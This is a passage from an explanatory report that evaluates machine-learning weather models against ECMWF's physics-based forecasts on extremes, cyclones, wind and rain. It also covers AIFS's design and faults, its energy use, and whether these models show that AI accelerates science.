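The other was how they had chosen the cases. Selecting days on which a record occurred favours a model that forecasts too many extremes, because its false alarms drop out of the sample. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. The sample was much smaller, but the result was similar.

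Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that the study compares GraphCast's estimate of a conditional mean with a single physical run from HRES, which is one of many possible outcomes. If a record has a 30% chance of occurring, a correct conditional mean will often lie below it. Looking only at the days when the record did occur then makes a correct forecast look like an underestimate.

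ECMWF's own forecasts support this objection. In 2022, HRES predicted higher temperatures than the ENS average in more than 80% of record-heat cases and had a much lower RMSE on them. Both forecasts come from the same physics-based system, so machine learning cannot have caused this difference.

The objection doesn't invalidate the check on forecast records, though, because a perfect conditional mean would have the lowest expected squared error in any set of cases chosen from the forecasts alone. HRES did better than GraphCast even in those cases, which suggests a real weakness in GraphCast. Limited training data may not fully explain this weakness, because the operational GraphCast had extra training on analyses from 2016 to 2021, a period that includes the test year.

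Wessel and colleagues avoided the mismatch by comparing ensembles with ensembles. They tested the operational GenCast and WeatherNext 2 against ENS on heat over land in 2022, starting all forecasts from ECMWF's operational analyses. Their main measure was the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of a record and $o$ is 1 if it occurs and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the record occurs and 0.09 if it doesn't. The score covers every day, including days without a record, so it also penalizes false alarms.

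They also included a version of ENS with a standard statistical correction, based on its errors in 2018 and 2019.

| | ENS | Corrected ENS | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement on ENS in Brier score, 72 hours ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every ensemble member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Actual records for each one forecast, 72 hours ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

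ENS missed far more records than the machine-learning models GenCast and WeatherNext 2. Correcting ENS removed this difference, but only because the corrected ensemble forecast too many records. GenCast and WeatherNext 2 forecast about the right number, and their probabilities were better than the corrected ensemble's.

The result depends partly on which analysis serves as the truth. The figures above use HRES-fc0, which contained 795,818 heat records in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5, ENS had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours, but the machine-learning models were ahead at 84 hours. For 2020, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat ENS when scored against ERA5 but came last against HRES-fc0. Each model did best against the kind of analysis it had trained on.

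Weather stations offer a more independent test, although both analyses use their readings. The gains were smaller at the 5,778 stations, where GenCast improved on ENS's Brier score for records by 7% at 72 hours and 16% at 84 hours, and WeatherNext 2 by 10% and 19%. All the ensembles did worse there. The machine-learning models missed 50% to 52% of records entirely, and ENS missed 62% to 63%.

For heat, most of the conflict between the two studies comes from their different methods. Zhang and colleagues showed that single forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather or FuXi predict the size of a record poorly. Wessel and colleagues showed that newer ensembles give better probabilities of record heat than ENS did in 2022, before ENS moved to a finer grid. They tested only one year and one variable, and they don't rule out problems with extrapolation. Neither study compares ensembles on cold or wind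 records.

### Cyclones, wind, rain and atmospheric rivers

The widest survey is by Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, who reviewed 73 studies. They excluded preprints, and so left out Wessel and colleagues. Their judgement that physics-based models keep the advantage on records rests mainly on Zhang and colleagues and a few case studies, nearly all of single forecasts. For extremes within the range of past weather, they found this pattern:

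| Hazard | Machine-learning models usually better | Physics-based models usually better |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme temperature | Tropics, summer heat, short to medium range | High latitudes, many land areas at longer lead times |
| Extreme wind | Errors at individual grid points, in some regions | Peak winds in storms |
| Heavy rain | Location of the heaviest rain, forecasts from high-resolution models | The most extreme amounts, against deterministic models |
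| Atmospheric rivers | Moisture transport and location | Detection, size and strength |
| Tropical cyclones | Track | Intensity |

Cyclone tracks are among the clearest successes. Over 2018 to 2021, GraphCast's track errors were significantly smaller than those of HRES at lead times from 18 hours to 4.75 days. Price and colleagues estimated that, for a user whose preparations cost 1% of the damage from an unprepared hit, GenCast's cyclone forecasts were worth 11% more than ENS's one day ahead and 106% more at five days, on a standard measure of economic value. Unusual tracks may be an exception. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that physics-based models did better on storms that changed direction abruptly.

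Storm intensity remains a weakness of machine-learning models. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three of them matched the American physics-based model on track but, unlike that model, made the storm too weak. The ranking on intensity can reverse when researchers check forecasts against ERA5 instead of best-track data, the specialist records of each storm. The best-track results deserve more weight because ERA5's grid is too coarse to capture the core of an intense cyclone.

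Results are similarly mixed for atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that bring much of the US West Coast's rain. GraphCast's error in moisture transport was 25% lower than HRES's at short lead times and 10% lower at long ones. But when researchers used software to identify individual rivers, those in machine-learning forecasts were too small, weak and smooth. Messori and colleagues note that developers designed many of these detection methods for physics-based models and reanalyses, which may bias the comparison.

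*Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments* (2026) finds a similar loss of extreme values in the conditions that favour tornadoes. Across ten events, the four models tested all tended to weaken the strongest signals of atmospheric instability and wind rotation at longer lead times. The study does not establish that the training objective was the cause.

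There is less evidence on rain, and which model does best often depends on the measure used. Over Bangladesh, GraphCast had the lowest RMSE for rain one to three days ahead, but gave more false alarms for extreme rainfall than the physics-based models. In the record rainfall in Henan, China, in July 2021, GraphCast located the rain better than HRES but underestimated the total.

Models may be able to forecast some local records without extrapolating beyond their training data. GraphCast and AIFS forecast the 2024 Dubai rainfall up to eight days ahead, although it was roughly twice the regional maximum in their training data. Researchers who studied the case attribute this to similar storms in other regions in the training data. FourCastNet struggled to predict Category 5 storms after researchers removed strong tropical cyclones worldwide from its training data.

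The best-supported remaining advantages of physics-based models are in forecasting cyclone intensity and peak winds, but most of the evidence comes from tests of deterministic machine-learning models. GenCast, a machine-learning ensemble, beat ENS in its developers' tests of extreme wind, at thresholds up to the top 0.01% of past values. Messori and colleagues found few independent tests of machine-learning ensembles, and no systematic peer-reviewed test of them on record-breaking events.

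## What has changed at ECMWF, and is it evidence that AI speeds up science?

Since 2025, ECMWF has run its own machine-learning system, AIFS, alongside the IFS. AIFS usually has lower errors, typically by 5% to 15%, and each forecast takes far less computing. This is good evidence that machine learning improves forecasts and reduces the computing they need, but much weaker evidence that AI speeds up scientific discovery, partly because AIFS still depends on the IFS for its training data and starting state.

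### How AIFS works

The single forecast, AIFS Single, became operational on 25 February 2025, and the 51-member ensemble, AIFS ENS, followed on 1 July. Version 2 of both became operational on 12 May 2026, together with a new version of the IFS, Cycle 50r1. AIFS runs four times a day and forecasts up to 15 days ahead on a grid of about 31 km, compared with 9 km for the IFS.

Like GraphCast, AIFS predicts the weather in six-hour steps from the two most recent states. A graph neural network condenses the input onto a coarser internal grid, a transformer processes it there, and a second graph network converts the result back to the full grid. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson) reports that the first ensemble version has 229 million parameters. Random noise in the transformer stage makes each ensemble member different.

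According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, training begins with ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022 and ends with operational analyses for 2018 to 2024. AIFS Single learns by minimising squared error, so it smooths its forecasts. For the ensemble, ECMWF used a loss based on the CRPS. The network makes two forecasts of the same state, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with different noise. With $y$ as the analysis, the two-member CRPS is

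$$\frac{|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|}{2}-\frac{|x_1-x_2|}{2}$$

If the true temperature is 21 degrees, a network that ignores its noise and forecasts 20 twice scores 1. Any pair of forecasts with the truth between them scores 0, whether the pair is 20 and 22 or 10 and 32. But a network that scatters its forecasts as widely as 10 and 32 will often put both on the same side of the truth, and a pair of 30 and 34 scores 9. Over many examples, the network does best by matching the real spread of outcomes.

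As with FGN, each forecast step takes a single pass through the network. Lang and Magnusson report that this method was also more accurate in tests than diffusion, which GenCast uses. Version 2 uses a new loss that scores the forecast at several spatial scales. It adds ocean waves, snow cover and a higher level in the stratosphere.

### ECMWF's own scores

*Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, is the most recent annual summary. The table combines its results with more detailed ones, mostly for version 1 of AIFS.

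| Quantity | AIFS compared with the IFS | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Most surface and upper-air variables, medium range | Errors typically 5–15% lower | Haiden and Chevallier |
| Rain, medium range | About 10% better, worth half a day to a day of lead time | Haiden and Chevallier |
| Tropical cyclones | Position errors much smaller, intensity errors generally larger | Haiden and Chevallier |
| 2 m temperature at stations, ensemble | CRPS up to 15% lower | Haiden |
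| 850 hPa temperature, ensemble | CRPS up to 10% lower | Haiden |
| 100 hPa temperature, ensemble | Worse | Lang and Magnusson |
| Wave height, AIFS Single v2 | Errors about 10% lower | Clare and colleagues |

The temperature figures come from Haiden (2026), *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*. The wave result comes from *Implementation of AIFS v2* by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, who checked the forecasts against satellite measurements.

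The advantage varies with lead time and place. Lang and Magnusson compared the first ensemble version with weather station observations and found that it beat the IFS on 2 m temperature throughout the forecast, but on rain only in the first half of the forecast. Haiden found that in winter AIFS ENS typically made 10% to 20% fewer large temperature errors outside the tropics, but AIFS Single did worse than the IFS in mountainous areas.

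These gains are large for weather forecasting. Haiden estimates that the IFS's 2 m temperature forecasts have improved by about 1% a year, and that AIFS adds 10% to 15%, or a decade or more of progress at that rate.

The lead looks smaller for the large-scale atmospheric flow. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, put it at about a third of a forecast day, similar to the IFS's own lead over other centres' physics-based models. They also found that the gap tends to shrink unless developers retrain the machine-learning models on newer analyses. The IFS had already moved slightly ahead of Pangu-Weather. An IFS upgrade in November 2024 improved its upper-air ensemble scores more than any other single upgrade since 2011.

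The May 2026 upgrade probably did not close the gap in temperature forecasts. Chevallier, Clare and Lang (2026), in *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*, report that the upgrade improved the IFS ensemble's 2 m temperature forecasts by 1% to 5% outside the tropics but worsened them by a similar amount in the tropics.

### Wind at weather stations

Wind near the ground is the clearest exception to AIFS's lead. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, published in June 2026, compares the two operational ensembles on 10 m wind speed at 9,246 weather stations worldwide from 13 September to 30 November 2025. The raw AIFS forecasts had a CRPS about 4% worse than that of the raw IFS forecasts at every lead time from one to 15 days.

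The study then corrected both ensembles statistically. One method replaces the 50 members with a normal distribution cut off at zero, because wind speed cannot be negative. Its location $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ come from the ensemble's mean $\bar f$ and variance $S^2$:

$$\mu=a+b^2\bar f,\qquad \sigma^2=c^2+d^2S^2$$

For each station and lead time, the method fits $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ to give the best CRPS over the previous 60 days. After this correction, the IFS was significantly better only for the first four days and on day 15. From day 5 to day 12, AIFS was slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

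The raw result may partly reflect the IFS's finer grid, which represents local terrain better. Correction mattered far more than the choice of model, and the two systems had similar skill once corrected. Both raw ensembles scored worse than a simple forecast built from each station's 50 latest observations, but after correction both beat it up to day 11.

Lang and Magnusson also found the IFS ensemble better on wind at stations. But ECMWF's advisory committee of national weather services noted in October 2025 that AIFS leads on 10 m wind, especially over Europe, and that the benefits are larger over flatter ground. Differences in stations, season and AIFS version may explain the disagreement. The June study covers less than three months and only one variable, so it does not contradict AIFS's lead on temperature or rain.

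### Known faults

AIFS often underestimates the size of local extremes. In April 2025, Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to the southern Alps. Both ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but underestimated the rainfall, and AIFS ENS underestimated it more. ECMWF reported that in another storm, AIFS Single placed the strongest wind more accurately than the IFS but forecast a maximum of 33 m/s, compared with 46 m/s in the IFS. However, AIFS ENS came closer than the IFS to the high temperatures observed in France on 30 April 2025.

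Some of the faults produce physically impossible weather. Soon after AIFS Single was launched, its forecasts began to show isolated spots of rain far from any weather system, which ECMWF staff called "rain pox". The affected places included the Fens of eastern England and a site in southern Mongolia. According to ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, the excess rain was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach about 25 mm.

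ECMWF (2026) traced the fault to a false relationship between soil moisture and rain. Rain wets the soil, but the model had also learned to forecast rain from wet soil. The error became visible when an IFS upgrade changed the soil moisture in the starting state. ECMWF retrained the model with 100 times less weight on soil moisture, which removed the spots without reducing overall skill.

The first version of AIFS ENS also produced traces of rain or snow in deserts, usually under 0.1 mm in six hours, which could add up to 4 mm over ten days. Version 2 reduces these traces by imposing physical limits, such as preventing negative rainfall values. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* also lists false patterns in pressure and temperature over high ground, mainly beyond day ten, and too much spread among the ensemble members. The excess spread probably arises because AIFS starts from perturbations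 designed for the IFS, which has larger errors.

### Dependence on the IFS

The May 2026 upgrade, Cycle 50r1, tested how much AIFS relies on the physics-based system. It improved the treatment of the ocean and sea ice, which changed the analysis that AIFS starts from. Clare and colleagues report that when ECMWF ran version 1 of AIFS from the new analysis, its 2 m temperature errors rose by up to 20%. The forecasts got worse because the new analysis, though better, no longer resembled the training data.

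ECMWF therefore had to retrain AIFS before it could upgrade the IFS, but it had only five months of data from prototypes of the new cycle. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, found that mixing these data with older analyses worked better than a final round of training on the new data alone. Version 2 of AIFS Single still had 2 m temperature errors up to about 30% higher than its predecessor's in parts of the Arctic when each was scored against its own analysis. The results were better against observations, and AIFS ENS generally still beat the IFS there.

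A separate ECMWF project may show whether this dependence is permanent. Direct observation prediction, or AI-DOP, uses a network to forecast directly from measurements by satellites, weather stations and other instruments, without an analysis. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) say in *AI-DOP* that earlier work had shown that such medium-range forecasts were possible. By November 2026, ECMWF was moving the system to real-time forecasting. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) gives examples of significant weather events that the system captured.

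Capturing selected events does not show that AI-DOP is as accurate as AIFS or the IFS on an ordinary day. Matching them over a full year, including in regions with few instruments, is a harder test. An analysis fills the gaps in those regions with a short physics-based forecast, whereas AI-DOP has to learn how to fill them from past measurements. If AI-DOP passes this test, machine learning could replace the physics-based steps of forecasting, and not only the last step, from the analysis to the forecast, which AIFS already replaces.

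### Speed and energy

Training a machine-learning weather model takes days or weeks, but running it takes minutes. In the table, TPUs are Google's AI chips and GH200s are Nvidia's.

| System | Training | One forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 4 weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips | 10 days ahead in under a minute on one chip |
| GenCast | 5 days on 32 TPU v5 chips | 15 days ahead in 8 minutes on one chip |
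| AIFS ENS | About a week on 32 GH200 chips (version 2) | 15 days ahead in under a minute on one chip |
| IFS at 9 km | None | 15 days ahead in about 52 minutes on 64 supercomputer nodes |

The AIFS running time comes from ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* repeats a common estimate that AIFS uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast than the IFS. This estimate leaves out several uses of energy.

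Training a machine-learning model for a week on 32 chips takes 5,376 chip-hours. Running four 51-member ensembles a day takes about 3.4 chip-hours if each member needs a full minute, so the training run equals more than four years of forecasts. If a machine-learning ensemble does use 1,000 times less energy than an IFS ensemble, and the chips draw similar power in training and forecasting, one training run uses about as much energy as two days of IFS ensemble forecasts. Failed experiments and repeated retraining would add to this.

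The comparison is also between a coarse model and a fine one. A physics-based model with a grid 3.4 times coarser has about a twelfth as many columns of air and can take longer time steps, so it needs roughly a fortieth of the computing. Much of the energy saving may therefore come from the coarser grid. But a 31 km version of the IFS would also be less accurate, so the estimate is fair as a comparison of the two forecasts that ECMWF issues.

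The largest omissions are ERA5 and the data assimilation that produces each starting state. AIFS needs both, although ECMWF would pay for them even without AIFS. ECMWF also still runs the IFS ensemble, so AIFS has added slightly to its computing so far instead of replacing any. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the IFS "indispensable" for high-resolution forecasts and for modelling the atmosphere together with the ocean and land. The savings matter most for work that previously required too much computing, such as running much larger ensembles.

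### Epoch AI's argument

*AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report by the research group Epoch AI, covers how AI could affect scientific research in four fields: weather forecasting, software engineering, mathematics and molecular biology. Google DeepMind, which developed GraphCast and GenCast, commissioned the report, but the conclusions are Epoch's own.

The report's argument starts from the computing used to train leading AI models, which has grown fourfold to fivefold a year since 2010 and which Epoch expects to keep growing at that rate until 2030. Epoch argues that once AI begins to improve at a task as models grow, it usually keeps improving, so today's test scores can indicate the minimum AI will be able to do in 2030. Epoch concludes that AI will become a valuable research tool, especially for work done at a computer.

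Weather models are a poor example of the first step. GenCast needed less than a fifth of GraphCast's training time on the same number of chips. The chips were newer, but much of GenCast's advantage came from a better method. Larger networks have since helped, as in Google's FGN, but weather models are still tiny compared with the general-purpose systems that Epoch's forecast is mainly about. Epoch says it is unclear how much more accurate short- and medium-range forecasts can become.

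Epoch cites the GenCast paper for its claim that AI can currently do 10% to 30% better on key variables such as temperature, pressure, wind and rain. The paper reports gains that large for only some variables, mostly at shorter lead times, and leaves rain out of its main results. A footnote in Epoch's report limits the figure to particular variables, places and times, and to a measure of economic value. The figure is too high as a general one, since GenCast's average gain over ENS in the 2023 test was under 5% and ECMWF's typical range for AIFS is 5% to 15%. ECMWF's result of about 10% for rain supports that part of the claim better than the GenCast paper does.

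Epoch also concedes that AI methods "augment numerical models rather than fully replacing them", because they learn from historical data produced by physics-based models. The Cycle 50r1 upgrade strengthens this point, since AIFS needed the IFS for its daily starting state as well as its training data.

### Better forecasts, cheaper research and faster discovery

The claim that AI is accelerating science could mean three different things, and the weather results support them to different degrees.

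AI has clearly produced better forecasts, which have practical value even if they teach scientists nothing new. Epoch cites an estimate that improvements in hurricane forecasting saved the United States $70 billion between 2007 and 2020. Most of that period came before the current machine-learning models, so the figure shows the value of better forecasts, not AI's contribution.

There is also reasonable evidence that AI has made some research cheaper. A team can train a competitive global model in about a week on 32 chips, and ECMWF publishes AIFS for anyone to download and run. ECMWF also added waves and snow cover to the ensemble within a year of launching it. Epoch expects low costs like these to let more researchers enter the field.

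But training and running a model are only part of the work. According to Pappenberger in *Creating new possibilities*, ECMWF began producing ERA6, the successor to ERA5, in 2026 after almost a decade of development. Epoch expects data to be the main constraint, because new measurements require funding, cooperation between institutions and sometimes permission to install instruments. A faster forecast model removes none of these delays. To show that research as a whole has sped up, someone would have to compare the time it takes to get from an idea to a tested improvement before and after these models arrived, because forecast scores do not measure it.

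The evidence for faster discovery is weakest. A discovery would be new knowledge about how the atmosphere works, and a network can forecast well without adding to that knowledge. AIFS Single beat the IFS on most measures while relying on a false link between soil moisture and rain, and people had to find the cause. Epoch raises the possibility that patterns learned by AI could lead researchers to new physical effects. It also mentions early work suggesting that useful forecasts of individual weather events may be possible beyond the traditional limit of about two weeks, which would count as a discovery if confirmed.

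AIFS is also a different kind of AI from the general research agents in many predictions about science. It does one task, turning one state of the atmosphere into the next, and cannot read papers, propose explanations or design experiments. Epoch makes the same distinction and finds the evidence stronger for specialised tools. General agents have begun to play a modest role in meteorology. ECMWF's *From question to forecast* (2026) explores how they can help people find and use its data. This could save researchers time, but we can't estimate how much from AIFS's forecast scores.
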